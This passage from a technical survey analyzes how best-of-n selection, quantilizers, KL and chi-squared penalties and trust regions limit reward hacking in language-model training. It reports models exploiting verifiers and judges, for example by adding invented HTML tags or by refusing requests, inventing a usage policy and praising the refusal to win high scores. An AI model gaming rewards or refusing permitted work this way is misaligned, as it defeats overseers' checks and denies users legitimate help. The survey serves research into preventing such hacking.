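n × ε × ln(1/ε) + coverage term

The first part is the loss from hacking, which grows with n. The coverage term measures how much of the comparison policy's behavior is too rare to appear in n samples, and it shrinks as n grows. Sriraman and Block also proved that, when n is chosen well, no other way of selecting from reference samples can improve on this guarantee by more than a logarithmic factor.

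However, their result measures performance by win rate, the probability that the selected response is truly better than a fresh reference sample. A response that does enormous damage therefore counts the same as one that is slightly worse than average. This makes win rate a poor measure for an agent that can delete files, though it may be sensible for chat responses. Sriraman and Block note that earlier work found best-of-n suboptimal for expected reward, where rare responses with extreme values matter much more.

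### Hedged variants

Several variants of best-of-n use the proxy while limiting how much they rely on its top score. Soft best-of-n draws n samples and picks one at random, with probability proportional to exp(λ × score). The choice is uniform when λ is zero and approaches ordinary best-of-n as λ grows. Khalaf and colleagues also propose Best-of-Poisson, which draws a random number of samples with an average of μ + 1. When scores are uniformly distributed, its KL divergence from the reference is within 0.007 nats of the minimum needed to achieve the same average proxy reward. It can make a response at most μ + 1 times as likely as it is under the reference, which is the same kind of cap as in best-of-n.

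To choose n, λ or μ, Khalaf and colleagues developed HedgeTune, which uses a sample of responses with both proxy and true scores to find the point where more selection stops raising the true score. In one test, they made the proxy wrong about only the top 5% of 60,000 responses. From around n = 50, the best λ gave a true reward about 10% higher than ordinary best-of-n. In another test, they trained small reward models on preferences from a larger one, with a quarter of the labels wrong in some runs. Where hacking appeared, the hedged methods stopped at or near the peak true reward. Where the proxy was at odds with the true reward throughout, the best choice was λ = 0, which means no selection.

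Hedging has worked less well for robots. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) covers models that turn images and instructions into movements. With 75 candidates per choice and 60 test cases, soft selection helped only modestly. No value of its softness parameter was best for both safe task completion and avoiding rule violations under every type of scoring error.

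*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) instead proposes changing the score by subtracting a penalty that is small for typical reference responses and large for atypical ones, because reward models are most reliable on typical responses. This reintroduces an explicit likelihood filter in a softer form, and it would also penalize novel correct solutions.

Policy Filtration instead removes samples whose rewards are unreliable, whether or not the responses are unusual. In *Policy Filtration for RLHF to Mitigate Noise in Reward Models*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2025) found that a reward model can be more accurate at some reward levels than at others. They compare filters by R², a measure of how well the rewards of the remaining samples predict their actual scores, and train with PPO on the samples the chosen filter keeps. For 7-billion-parameter models, they report gains of 7.9% on the coding benchmark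 HumanEval, 0.7% on MBPP and 10.0% on a harder set of LeetCode problems.

In principle, this could remove a common hack that every likelihood filter would accept, if the hack's reward falls in a range that the developers know to be unreliable. It cannot do so with a pass-or-fail verifier, which gives hacks and correct solutions the same reward. Policy Filtration and HedgeTune also both need some true scores, which are hardest to get for the tasks where hacking is hardest to detect.

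Sriraman and Block's own variant runs without true scores but still has a parameter to tune. It draws N responses and returns a random one from the top N/M. With M = 16 and N = 1,600, it picks from the best 100. Drawing more samples locates the top sixteenth more precisely but does not make the selection stricter, so the harm from hacking depends on M and does not grow with N. As N increases, the variant approaches a quantilizer with q = 1/M.

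### Quantilizers and their guarantee

A quantilizer ranks the reference policy's possible actions by proxy reward, then samples from the top fraction q in proportion to their reference probabilities. Jessica Taylor proposed it for a 2016 workshop as a safer alternative to agents that maximize a goal, according to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement *New paper*. At q = 1, a quantilizer imitates the reference. As q approaches zero, it always picks the highest-scoring action that the reference could produce. Filtered behavior cloning on the top 10% of trajectories trains an approximate quantilizer with q = 0.1.

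The quantilizer's guarantee is about costs that the proxy leaves out. Let c(x) ≥ 0 be the hidden cost of trajectory x, which nobody needs to know. The quantilizer's probabilities Q(x) are π_ref(x)/q within the top fraction, at most that at its boundary, and zero below it. Therefore

expected cost = Σ Q(x) c(x) ≤ Σ [π_ref(x)/q] c(x) = (1/q) × expected cost under the reference

With q = 0.1, the expected cost is at most 10 times the reference's, and with q = 0.01, at most 100 times. This holds for any non-negative cost, however large it is and whichever actions incur it. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilizing to picking an apple from a large heap with one rotten apple, where the pick is probably safe even if nobody has inspected every apple.

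Taylor also proved that no strategy can do better under the same conditions. Let t be the highest ratio S(x)/π_ref(x) for a strategy S. In the worst case, the entire hidden cost falls on the trajectory with that ratio, and the expected cost of S is t times the reference's. To guarantee an expected cost of at most 1/q times the reference's, a strategy must therefore keep every ratio at or below 1/q. To get the highest proxy reward within this limit, it should give the best trajectory as much probability as the limit allows, then the next best, and so on until it has assigned all the probability, which is what the quantilizer does. If a strategy uses even one trajectory that the reference never produces, its expected cost relative to the reference's has no upper limit.

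The bound is useful only for hacks that are much rarer than q. Suppose the score ranks the rare exploit first, followed by the novel solution, the common shortcut and then the ordinary solution. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 then produces the exploit 1% of the time (0.0001/0.01), the novel solution 10% and the shortcut the remaining 89%, so 90% of its output is hacks. The reference produces the shortcut 2% of the time, so the bound on the shortcut is 100 times that, or 200%, which excludes nothing. In general, a hack that the reference produces with a probability of q or more can make up all of the quantilizer's output.

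Pass-or-fail scores behave differently because of ties. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) defines a quantilizer that divides probability among tied actions in proportion to their reference probabilities. For any q below the reference's pass rate, it samples from the passing responses in their original proportions. Ideal filtered behavior cloning does the same, so the hack share again stays at 16.6%.

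### Carey's tests

The guarantee assumes that the hidden part of the true reward is never positive. In *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, Carey (2019) examined what happens without this assumption. If hidden benefits can be as large as b, the guaranteed performance falls by a further (1/q − 1) × b, which is 99b for q = 0.01. This is because large hidden benefits elsewhere in the reference's behavior could offset serious costs in the top fraction and make the reference look safe on average. If hidden losses are limited but hidden benefits are not, either pure imitation or pure maximization has a better guarantee than quantilizing. If neither is limited, only imitation has any guarantee.

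Carey then tested quantilizers in three simulated environments, each with a proxy that reinforcement learning could exploit.

| Environment | Proxy reward | What the designer wanted | Human demonstrations | What the maximizer did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | Distance to the right | Reach the finish quickly | 901 | Stayed on the right-hand hill |
| Hopper | Average forward lean | Stay up and move forward | 3,835 | Leaned forward and fell over |
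| Video Pinball | Game score | A high score without trapping the ball | 380 | Trapped the ball between two bumpers |

The quantilizers were small neural networks that imitated the top fraction q of the demonstrations, with q as low as 0.01. In all three environments, they had a higher true reward than the agents trained to maximize the proxy.

The quantilizers did less well against plain imitation of all the demonstrations. In Hopper, the quantilizer with q = 0.01 did much better than imitation, while those with larger q did about as well as imitation. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. Video Pinball was the only environment where the theoretical guarantee applied.

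Carey points out that a trained network only approximates the ideal quantilizer and learns from a limited sample of the reference's behavior. The small sample probably mattered, since the top 1% of the demonstrations was 38 trajectories in Hopper but only 9 in Mountain Car and 4 in Video Pinball. A language model can generate far more samples, so this problem should be smaller for current systems. The experiments support quantilizing over maximizing a bad proxy, but they are only weak evidence that quantilizing improves on imitation.

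### Is the gain worth the cost?

*Quantilizers and Generative Models*, an online essay, argues that quantilizing adds little to a model that already imitates people. Quantilizing makes both unusually good and unusually dangerous outputs more common, so any gain in power comes with an equal loss of safety. The gain is also small for the computation involved, since finding one output in the top 1% takes about 100 samples and provides log₂ 100, or 6.6, bits of selection. Developers might do better to spend the computation on a larger model.

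One commenter replies that the comparison should be with agents that maximize a goal directly, since quantilizers were never meant to be safer than the model they sample from. How much the trade-off matters also depends on how common the good and bad outcomes are. Suppose a model solves a problem in 1% of attempts and does something catastrophic in one attempt per billion. With q = 0.01 and a score that ranks solutions first, the quantilizer solves the problem nearly every time, and the probability of a catastrophe is at most one in ten million. The trade-off is good in this case but bad when the desired outcome is about as rare as the catastrophe, as with the novel solution and the rare exploit. The same commenter worries more that the reference may be unsafe to begin with, which no choice of q below 1 can fix.

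*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) also argues that limiting how hard an agent optimizes would probably reduce performance too much to justify the added safety, because it restricts all the agent's planning, useful or harmful. Choosing q is difficult too. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) leaves open how a quantilizing agent could set its own threshold from experience instead of using a number chosen in advance.

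The comments also suggest ways to reduce the number of attempts needed. Developers could train a new model on the filtered outputs so that it produces top-1% work in a single attempt, then repeat the process, raising the standard each time. This is essentially how RAFT works, and each round weakens the 1/q guarantee.

### How selection compounds over rounds

Suppose the rare exploit scores highest and a quantilizer uses q = 0.01. The first round raises the exploit's probability from 0.01% to 1%. The developers then train a model to reproduce the quantilizer's output distribution exactly and use that model as the reference for a second round. The exploit now makes up the top 1% of what the reference produces, so the second quantilizer chooses it every time.

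Each round kept within its guarantee, since it made the exploit only 100 times more probable. But the top 1% of the top 1% is the top 0.01% of the original distribution, and k rounds with the same ranking are equivalent to one quantilizer with fraction qᵏ. The limit on hidden cost therefore grows from 1/q to (1/q)ᵏ. To keep the total factor at 100 over ten rounds, developers would need q ≈ 0.63, so each round would discard only about 37% of the samples.

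Best-of-n compounds in the same way. If a model learns to reproduce the winners of best-of-16 and then generates the samples for another best-of-16, the result is equivalent to best-of-256. Four such rounds are equivalent to best-of-65,536, which would select the exploit 99.9% of the time, even though each round stays within 1.84 nats of the one before.

Compounding can also happen within a single trajectory. According to MIRI's announcement, ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games, where an agent makes many decisions in a row. Quantilizing each token with q = 0.5 can make a 20-token sequence 2²⁰ (about a million) times more probable than under the reference policy. Ranking whole trajectories avoids this but requires many complete attempts for each output.

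Because real batches are finite, the outcome depends partly on luck. With 1,000 samples and q = 0.01, the exploit has a 9.5% chance of appearing in the first batch. If it appears once, it is one of the ten trajectories kept and makes up 10% of the training data. The next batch contains around 100 exploits, more than enough to fill all ten places. If it does not appear, training on the other trajectories may make it even rarer. A run with many prompts has many chances for an exploit to take over in this way, and a model that learns an exploit on one prompt may use it on others.

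A pass-or-fail verifier prevents this kind of escalation as long as honest solutions pass as reliably as hacks, but often they do not. Suppose a hack always passes, while honest attempts pass half the time for reasons the model cannot yet control. As with the two levers, each round of filtered behavior cloning doubles the odds of the hack relative to an honest attempt. A hack that starts with a probability of 0.0001 would make up more than half of all attempts after 14 rounds. Each round at most doubles the hack's probability, so no single round would look alarming. Developers would have to keep comparing the policy with the original reference to detect the overall change.

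## The KL penalty: discouraging unlikely trajectories without excluding them

The KL penalty compares the current policy with the original reference during training. It reduces the reward by an amount that grows as the policy moves away from the reference. The penalty doesn't exclude any trajectory, so even one that the reference almost never produces can come to dominate the policy's output if its reward is high enough to outweigh the penalty.

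### The objective and its optimum

With a KL penalty, training maximizes

J(π) = Σ π(x) R(x) − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where R is the proxy reward and β is the price of one nat of divergence, in units of reward. Since the divergence is an average of log ratios, this amounts to charging each sampled trajectory β × ln(π(x)/π_ref(x)).

The best policy for this objective has a simple form:

π*(x) = π_ref(x) × exp(R(x)/β) / Z

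where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, solve this equation for R(x) and substitute the result into the objective, which becomes

J(π) = β ln Z − β × KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term is the same for every policy. The divergence in the second term is zero when π equals π* and positive otherwise, so π* is the only optimum, though real training runs only approximate it. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) uses this identity to treat penalized training as imitation of π*, and *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the same optimum using a Lagrange multiplier.

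The exponential is never zero, so every response that the reference can produce keeps some probability. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) presents this as protection against collapse onto a single response, but the protection can be very weak. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) models training with a verifier that makes mistakes, where the probability of bad answers can rise to 1. Any positive β keeps that probability below 1, but the level where it settles can get arbitrarily close to 1 as β shrinks.

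### Equal scores keep their odds

For any two responses, Z cancels:

π*(x) / π*(y) = π_ref(x)/π_ref(y) × exp((R(x) − R(y))/β)

If x and y have the same reward, the exponential equals 1 and their odds are the same as under the reference. In the example of five responses to a coding prompt, all four passing responses score 1. The optimal policy passes 27% of the time at β = 1 and 95% of the time at β = 0.2, but hacks make up 16.6% of passing responses in both cases. That share is the same as under the reference for every value of β.

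The penalty also holds back discoveries. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) point out in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that lowering β does not help a rare correct solution catch up with a common one. Their remedy, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation, picks a good response that the reference often produces and gives each rarer good response a bonus that makes up for its lower reference probability. At β = 0.05, the novel solution in the example would get a bonus of 0.05 × ln 100, or 0.23, over the ordinary one. But if every response that passes the verifier counts as good, the rare exploit gets an even larger bonus, 0.35. All four passing responses would then have a probability of 25%, and the hack share would rise from 16.6% to 50%. The method improved diversity without losing quality in their tests on language models and molecular design, but it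 depends on a sound check of quality.

Keeping the reference's odds through the KL penalty helps only if the base model's mix of accepted answers is better than the mix that training would otherwise reach. In one experiment in *Wrong the Same Way* (2026), training pushed the hack share about 10 percentage points below what filtering the base model's answers would have given. Raising β to 0.3 erased that improvement and cut accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%.

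A run that falls short of the optimum can also lose variety with little penalty. If the policy in the coding example gave the common shortcut every time, its divergence from the reference would be ln(1/0.02), or 3.9 nats, compared with 2.1 nats for a policy that keeps all four passing responses in their reference proportions. At β = 0.05, this changes the objective by only 0.09. The divergence penalizes a policy for producing responses that are unlikely under the reference, but it barely penalizes dropping most of the likely ones, so a model can collapse onto a few shortcuts that the reference already contains. *ARMOR* (2026) attributes a drop in performance under standard penalties to this property.

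### What a small advantage in score can buy

Now suppose the rare exploit scores 1.5 while the other passing responses still score 1. The optimal policy changes with β as follows.

| β | Passes the verifier | Rare exploit | Hack share | KL from the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 0.1% | 16.7% | 0.4 nats |
| 0.2 | 95% | 1.0% | 17.4% | 1.8 nats |
| 0.1 | over 99.9% | 10.9% | 25.6% | 2.5 nats |
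| 0.07 | over 99.9% | 51% | 59% | 5.0 nats |
| 0.05 | over 99.9% | 95% | 96% | 8.6 nats |

At β = 0.05, the exploit is about 9,500 times as probable as it was under the reference. The penalty for this increase is 0.05 × ln 9,500, or 0.46, which is less than the exploit's extra reward of 0.5. The penalty is this small because it grows only with the logarithm of the probability ratio. The exploit becomes as probable as all the other passing responses combined when β falls to 0.5 / ln(0.121/0.0001), or 0.070. If the exploit were a thousand times rarer under the reference, β would only have to fall to 0.036.

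A hard cap on the ratio, by contrast, limits the exploit's share of the policy however high it scores. With a cap of 100, as in a quantilizer with q = 0.01, that share is at most 1%. If the other passing responses kept their old proportions, the hack share would be 17.4%.

Many recipes use a β far below the values in the table. At β = 0.001, an advantage of 0.01 in reward multiplies a response's odds by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. GX-Chen and colleagues note that the optimum at that strength is effectively a single solution. A pass-or-fail verifier doesn't produce such small differences in reward, but a reward model does, and so does any bonus for speed, style or length.

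### When the reward has a heavy tail

The exploit above had a fixed score, but if the errors in the reward can be arbitrarily large, the penalty can fail even while the divergence stays close to zero. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) treat the proxy reward as the sum of the true reward and an error. A distribution has a heavy tail if the chance of exceeding t shrinks more slowly than any exponential in t. They proved that if the proxy reward has a heavy tail under the reference policy, then for any target proxy reward, however high, and any limit on the divergence, however small, some policy reaches the target within the limit.

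The proof moves a little probability to the extreme responses. Suppose all scores are at least 1 and the chance that a reference response scores above t is 1/t³. Consider a policy that gives those responses a total probability of 10/t and keeps the relative probabilities of the rest unchanged. At t = 1,000, the policy gives a probability of 1% to responses that the reference produces once in a billion attempts. The average score rises by about 15, and the divergence is 0.15 nats. At t = 1,000,000, the rise is again about 15, but the divergence is only 0.0003 nats. The divergence is roughly the probability moved times the log of the ratio between the extreme responses' new and old probabilities, and as t grows, the probability moved shrinks much faster than the log grows. If the tail were exponential, with a chance of e⁻ᵗ, the same move would produce a divergence of about 10 nats for any large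 t.

The true reward may not improve at all. If it has a light tail, its average can change only slightly while the divergence is tiny, so as the divergence approaches zero, the policy does no better than the reference. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

The result reverses if the error and the true reward are independent and both have light tails, and the true reward has no upper limit. Weakening the penalty then raises the true reward without limit. Kwa and colleagues found the same difference between light and heavy tails, under slightly stronger conditions, for a rule that keeps only responses scoring above a rising threshold. With heavy-tailed error, responses that pass a very high threshold are no better on average than unselected ones, because an extreme score most likely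 comes from an extreme error. Filtered behavior cloning with an ever stricter threshold would have this weakness too.

### Do real reward models have heavy tails?

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and one based on Pythia 1.4B. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and used Starling to score 16,000 sequences written by Llama 7B-chat. The Pythia scores on random text and the Starling scores on Llama's text looked roughly normal, which means light tails. The result for Starling on random text was ambiguous.

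Sampling reveals little about the far end of a tail, so the researchers also searched directly for token sequences that Starling would score highly. The best one they found had a log probability of about −1,340 under Llama. A policy that used it 1% of the time would diverge from Llama by 13.35 nats and gain less than 0.03 in average reward. Best-of-n would need about 1.7 million samples to diverge that far. For these models, the search found no way to get enormous rewards with little divergence from Llama, though a stronger search might find one.

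There are other reasons not to read the theorem as a prediction. It shows that bad policies exist, not that training finds them, and Kwa and colleagues think that training with a fixed β will more likely end with both a large reward and a large divergence. They are more worried about setups that hold the divergence at a target value. Once the reward is large in such a setup, making the hacks more extreme raises it further without increasing the divergence, while maintaining the quality of the other responses adds comparatively little reward. A bounded reward, such as a pass or a fail, removes the heavy tail. But a bound can misstate the goal, since a stock-trading agent with clipped rewards would have no incentive to avoid huge losses.

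The favorable result is just as fragile, because it requires the error to be independent of the true reward. Suppose true quality is normally distributed, and the proxy is exactly right about very good and very bad responses but makes large random errors about mediocre ones. Although the errors average zero at every level of quality, the highest proxy scores go to mediocre responses with large positive errors, so extreme selection favors those responses. Kwa and colleagues concede that independence seems to fail in practice, and they conclude that the KL penalty alone cannot explain why training on human preferences has worked as well as it has.

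### Overoptimization curves

Well before these theorems, experiments had shown true reward rising and then falling as training went on. The classic measurements are those of Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human ratings were too expensive to collect in bulk, so they let a reward model with 6 billion parameters stand in for human judgment. They called it the gold model, trained smaller proxy models on its preferences, and optimized GPT-3-style policies against the proxies. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold reward followed

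best-of-n: d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: d × (a − b × ln d)

where a and b are constants that depend on the method and the proxy. The curve for best-of-n, fitted on up to 1,000 samples, correctly predicted results for up to 60,000. From the formulas, best-of-n loses its entire gain at 4 times the divergence where it peaked, and reinforcement learning at about 7.4 times. Reinforcement learning also used far more divergence to achieve the same improvement. Gao and colleagues therefore warned against using KL to compare how hard different methods optimize.

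Gao and colleagues found that, for a given divergence, the gold reward was the same with or without the KL penalty, which acted much like stopping the run early. The penalty did let the policy reach a higher proxy reward at the same divergence, so it widened the gap between proxy and gold reward. They cautioned that this finding could be sensitive to training settings.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. Liu, Yu and colleagues repeated the gold-model design with language models as judges in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026). When the training judge gave scores without reasoning first, its scores rose while the gold judge's fell.

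Judges that reasoned before scoring did not prevent reward hacking, even though the gold judge gave the resulting policies high scores. Liu and colleagues read the outputs and found that the policies had learned to refuse the request, invent a usage policy that justified the refusal, and add an assessment praising it. The gold judge scored these outputs highly, as did GPT-4.1 on a public benchmark. A curve of gold reward against divergence cannot reveal a hack that the gold judge also scores highly.

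*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) suggests that the penalty's results may be weak because it controls how far the policy moves, while hacking depends on the direction of movement. In its tests with a summarization model, raising β kept the policy closer to the reference but reduced exploration. A method that suppressed only the updates where the reward model was unreliable reached a higher peak gold reward.

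### From KL to a hard cap

The KL penalty and the hard cap are two members of one family. The Rényi divergence of order k is

D_k(π ‖ π_ref) = 1/(k − 1) × ln Σ π_ref(x) × (π(x)/π_ref(x))ᵏ

As k approaches 1, the Rényi divergence of order k becomes the KL divergence. At k = 2, it equals ln(1 + χ²), where χ² (chi-squared) is the average of the ratio π/π_ref over samples from π, minus 1. As k goes to infinity, it becomes the logarithm of the largest ratio, so limiting it sets a hard cap on that ratio. Higher orders put more weight on the responses whose probability has risen most relative to π_ref. For the earlier example of a response raised from 0.0001 to 0.01, the divergence is 0.036 nats at order 1, 0.68 at order 2, and 4.6 at infinity.

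A χ² penalty changes what a higher score can buy. For the objective of average reward minus λ × χ², the best policy has

π(x)/π_ref(x) = (R(x) + constant) / (2λ), or zero where this is negative

so the ratio grows in a straight line with the reward instead of exponentially. With the exploit scoring 1.5 and λ = 0.05, the optimal policy always passes and uses the exploit only 0.13% of the time. The two coefficients are not in comparable units, but no KL penalty in the earlier table achieved both. The exploit makes up half of the policy only when λ falls to about 0.00005. Equal rewards still get equal ratios, however, so the common shortcut keeps its place and the hack share stays at 16.6%.

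For many heavy-tailed rewards, an order-2 penalty also prevents a policy from gaining a large average reward at a small divergence. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the gain is at most the standard deviation of the reward under the reference times the square root of χ². In the example with a tail of 1/t³, the standard deviation is 0.87, so a gain of 15 needs a χ² of at least 300, however the policy distributes its probability. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves similar limits for a broad class of heavy-tailed rewards. In its experiments, with artificial heavy tails and with token sequences designed to fool the reward model, higher-order penalties kept proxy and gold rewards in better agreement than KL did.

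A higher order again makes it harder to find good solutions that are rare under the reference. *Rényi divergence as a secondary objective*, an online post that proposed interpolating between the KL optimum and a quantilizer in this way, gives the example of a Sudoku program that cannot solve puzzles the way a person would. The reference imitates human play within the limits of the program's abilities, and it rarely reaches a solution. With a penalty on the largest ratio, the program will usually fail too, unless the penalty is very weak. A KL penalty can allow it to succeed, but perhaps by a method that no person would use. Developers who want solutions the reference rarely finds have to accept high ratios on some trajectories.

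### Correlated proxies and visited states

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) derives a χ² penalty from a definition of reward hacking. A proxy counts as reasonable if it correlates with the true reward across the states and actions that a base policy (the reference) visits. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimized for such a proxy earns less true reward than the base policy.

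Laidlaw and colleagues' definition of reward hacking is more lenient than the hack share. In the earlier example of a trained model, 53% of passes were hacks, but the model does not count as reward hacking under their definition because it also gave a correct solution 35% of the time, up from 10.1%. The policy at β = 0.05 in the table above does count, since it gives a correct solution only 4.3% of the time.

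Let r be the correlation. Measure both rewards in standard deviations from their averages under the base policy, and write the proxy as r times the true reward plus an error. The error has variance 1 − r², so by the same inequality as before, moving to a new policy can raise its average by at most √((1 − r²) × χ²). Rearranging gives their main theorem:

true gain ≥ (1/r) × (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²))

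In the coding example with pass-or-fail scores, r is 0.90. For the policy that always passes and keeps the reference's odds, χ² is 7.3. The theorem guarantees that this policy gives a correct solution at least 61% of the time, and the actual rate is 83%. The guarantee is useful here, but developers usually don't know r, because calculating it requires true rewards.

The theorem applies to the states a policy visits, whereas the usual KL penalty compares two policies' actions in the same state. Small differences in actions can add up to large differences in states. In a simulation of diabetes care, a policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step stayed close to the base policy in its actions but drove glucose far outside the healthy range. The two comparisons are equivalent for a chatbot that writes one response, but Laidlaw and colleagues expect them to differ for agents that use tools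 or hold long conversations. Visit frequencies have no simple formula, so they train a second network to distinguish the two policies' states and estimate the ratio of the frequencies from its output.

The table shows the median true reward from tests of the penalties in five environments, where higher is better. "Choices" means a penalty on action probabilities, and "visits" means a penalty on how often the policy reaches each state and takes each action there.

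| Environment | Base policy | No penalty | KL on choices | KL on visits | χ² on visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.25 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.73 | −11.17 |
| Glucose control (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −48.9 | −47.6 |
| Chatbot trained on preferences | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | same as choices | 16.94 |
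| Tomato-watering gridworld | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 6.86 | 9.17 |

Every penalty prevented the collapse that occurred without one. In glucose control, nearly all the further improvement came from penalizing visits instead of choices, and switching from KL to χ² added little. The gridworld is the clearest case for χ². For the chatbot, the gap between KL and χ² is smaller than the variation between runs with KL. These numbers use the best coefficient for each method, which developers could identify only by measuring the true reward. Laidlaw and colleagues found that χ² and visit penalties worked over a wider range of coefficients, which may matter more in practice than the best score.

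### Charging only the suspicious samples

A uniform KL penalty discourages sound discoveries as well as hacks. *GARDO* (He, Ye et al., 2025) applies the penalty selectively when training image generators, where hacks are often easy to see. For example, a model rewarded for legible text learned to produce noisy images with blurred backgrounds.

GARDO ranks each batch of images by the proxy reward and by two other reward models. It applies the KL penalty only to images that the proxy ranks much higher than the other two do, about 10% of the batch, because it treats them as suspect. The method also periodically updates the reference policy and gives extra credit to good images that differ from the rest of their group.

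For the text-rendering task, He and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium for 600 steps. One of their checks on image quality was HPSv3, a model of human preference that they did not use in training.

| Method | Text accuracy | HPSv3 score | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.58 | 9.70 | 21.84 |
| GRPO without a penalty | 0.93 | 8.11 | 18.15 |
| GRPO with a uniform penalty | 0.86 | 9.89 | 21.32 |
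| GARDO | 0.92 | 9.75 | 21.60 |

GARDO kept nearly all the gain in text accuracy without the loss of quality. Its results were mixed on a scene-composition task, where it matched unpenalized training on the proxy, at 0.95, but scored 9.27 on HPSv3, below the untrained model's 9.70 and the uniform penalty's 10.17. GARDO did best on a test of novelty. After training on prompts with one to nine objects, it drew ten correctly 38% of the time, compared with 28% without a penalty, 9% with a strong uniform penalty and 1% before training.

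The selection relies on disagreement between reward models rather than on likelihood, so it could catch a hack that the reference policy often produces. But once it flags an image, the penalty only pulls the policy back toward the reference, which does little against such a hack. The selection also needs other reward models that do not share the proxy's flaw, and these are easier to find for images than for code.

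### Who still uses the penalty

Developers of reasoning models have mostly stopped using the KL penalty, often for reasons unrelated to reward hacking. *Aryabhata 2* (2026), a report on a model for science and mathematics problems, dropped it because the reference model would not fit in the memory of two H100 chips alongside the policy. Liu and colleagues left it out by default because it brought no gain. *PrAg-PO* (2026) tried a fairly strong penalty (β = 0.04) in long runs on mathematics and found that it delayed collapse but gave much lower accuracy than the paper's own method.

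*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch et al., 2026) lists GLM-4.5 and Olmo among the models trained without the KL penalty, and says that Kimi's developers kept it in 2025 for stability. According to Lambert, they had dropped it by Kimi K3. The paper's experiments with small Qwen2.5 models suggest when the penalty is worth using. The three tasks below use the same grade-school mathematics problems or general instructions, but their rewards come from different sources.

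| Task and source of reward | Model size | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient regularization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, rule-based check | 0.5B | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| Mathematics, rule-based check | 1.5B | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |
| Mathematics, language model as judge | 0.5B | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| Mathematics, language model as judge | 1.5B | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |
| Instructions, reward model (win rate) | 3B | 44.2% | 52.8% | 59.2% |

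With a sound rule-based check, the penalty either lowered accuracy or made no difference. With a weak judge, it could determine whether the run worked at all. Without the penalty, the models learned to exploit the judge by adding extra brackets and invented HTML tags. Gao and colleagues saw no benefit beyond early stopping, perhaps because they used different reward models and settings. These results at least show that it is risky to drop the penalty on tasks where the score is easier to exploit based on evidence from mathematics problems with known answers.

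Gradient regularization did better than the KL penalty in every row. It penalizes the size of the policy gradient, which steers training toward regions where small parameter changes barely affect the reward, and it uses no reference policy. Ackermann and colleagues argue that hacks tend to occur at sharp peaks of the proxy reward, but they acknowledge that the method might encourage hacking if the proxy also has a broad, flat region of wrong answers.

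Some recent methods keep a KL term for stability. *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (Zhang et al., 2026) corrects how the term enters the gradient and updates the reference during training. It reports gains of up to 6 percentage points on competition mathematics over DAPO, a popular variant of GRPO, but it also changes the clipping, so the gains may not all come from the KL term. In *Target Policy Optimization* (2026), removing the KL term made GRPO collapse on tasks with a reward only at the end, with errors increasing during training. The term in those runs measured the distance from the rollout policy, which had generated the latest batch, so it limited how fast the model changed but not how much it could change in total.

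## Trust regions and sequence masks: filters against a moving reference

The KL penalty usually compares the current policy with a model that stays fixed for the whole run. Trust regions and sequence masks compare it with the rollout policy, the copy of the model that generated the latest batch. Each batch comes from a newer copy, so the reference moves with the policy. These filters keep training stable by limiting how far the policy moves while it learns from one batch, but they do not limit how far it moves over hundreds of batches.

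### Why a batch goes stale

A policy gradient shows which small change to the policy would raise the expected reward, but it can be badly wrong about large changes. Suppose either of two edits would fix a bug, but making both breaks the program again. The policy makes each edit independently with probability 0.1, so it succeeds 18% of the time. The gradient at this point implies that each percentage point added to both probabilities adds 1.6 points to the success rate. Extrapolating from the gradient gives a gain of 8 points for raising both probabilities to 0.15, close to the actual gain of 7.5. It gives an impossible gain of 144 points for raising both to 1, when the policy would actually make both edits every time and always fail.

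Yoon, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Step Likelihood-Ratio Correction for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, give an exact formula for the change in expected reward. Let ρ_t be the probability ratio of token t, current policy over rollout policy, and T the length of the response. Then

gain = average over rollout samples of R × Σ_t (ρ_t − 1) × (ρ_{t+1} × … × ρ_T)

The last bracket corrects for the tokens after token t, which the new policy would also choose differently. This product of thousands of ratios varies widely from sample to sample, so PPO and GRPO set it to 1. In the worst case, the resulting error grows with the square of the response length and the square of the largest per-token difference between the policies, so the simplified formula is reliable only while the two policies are close.

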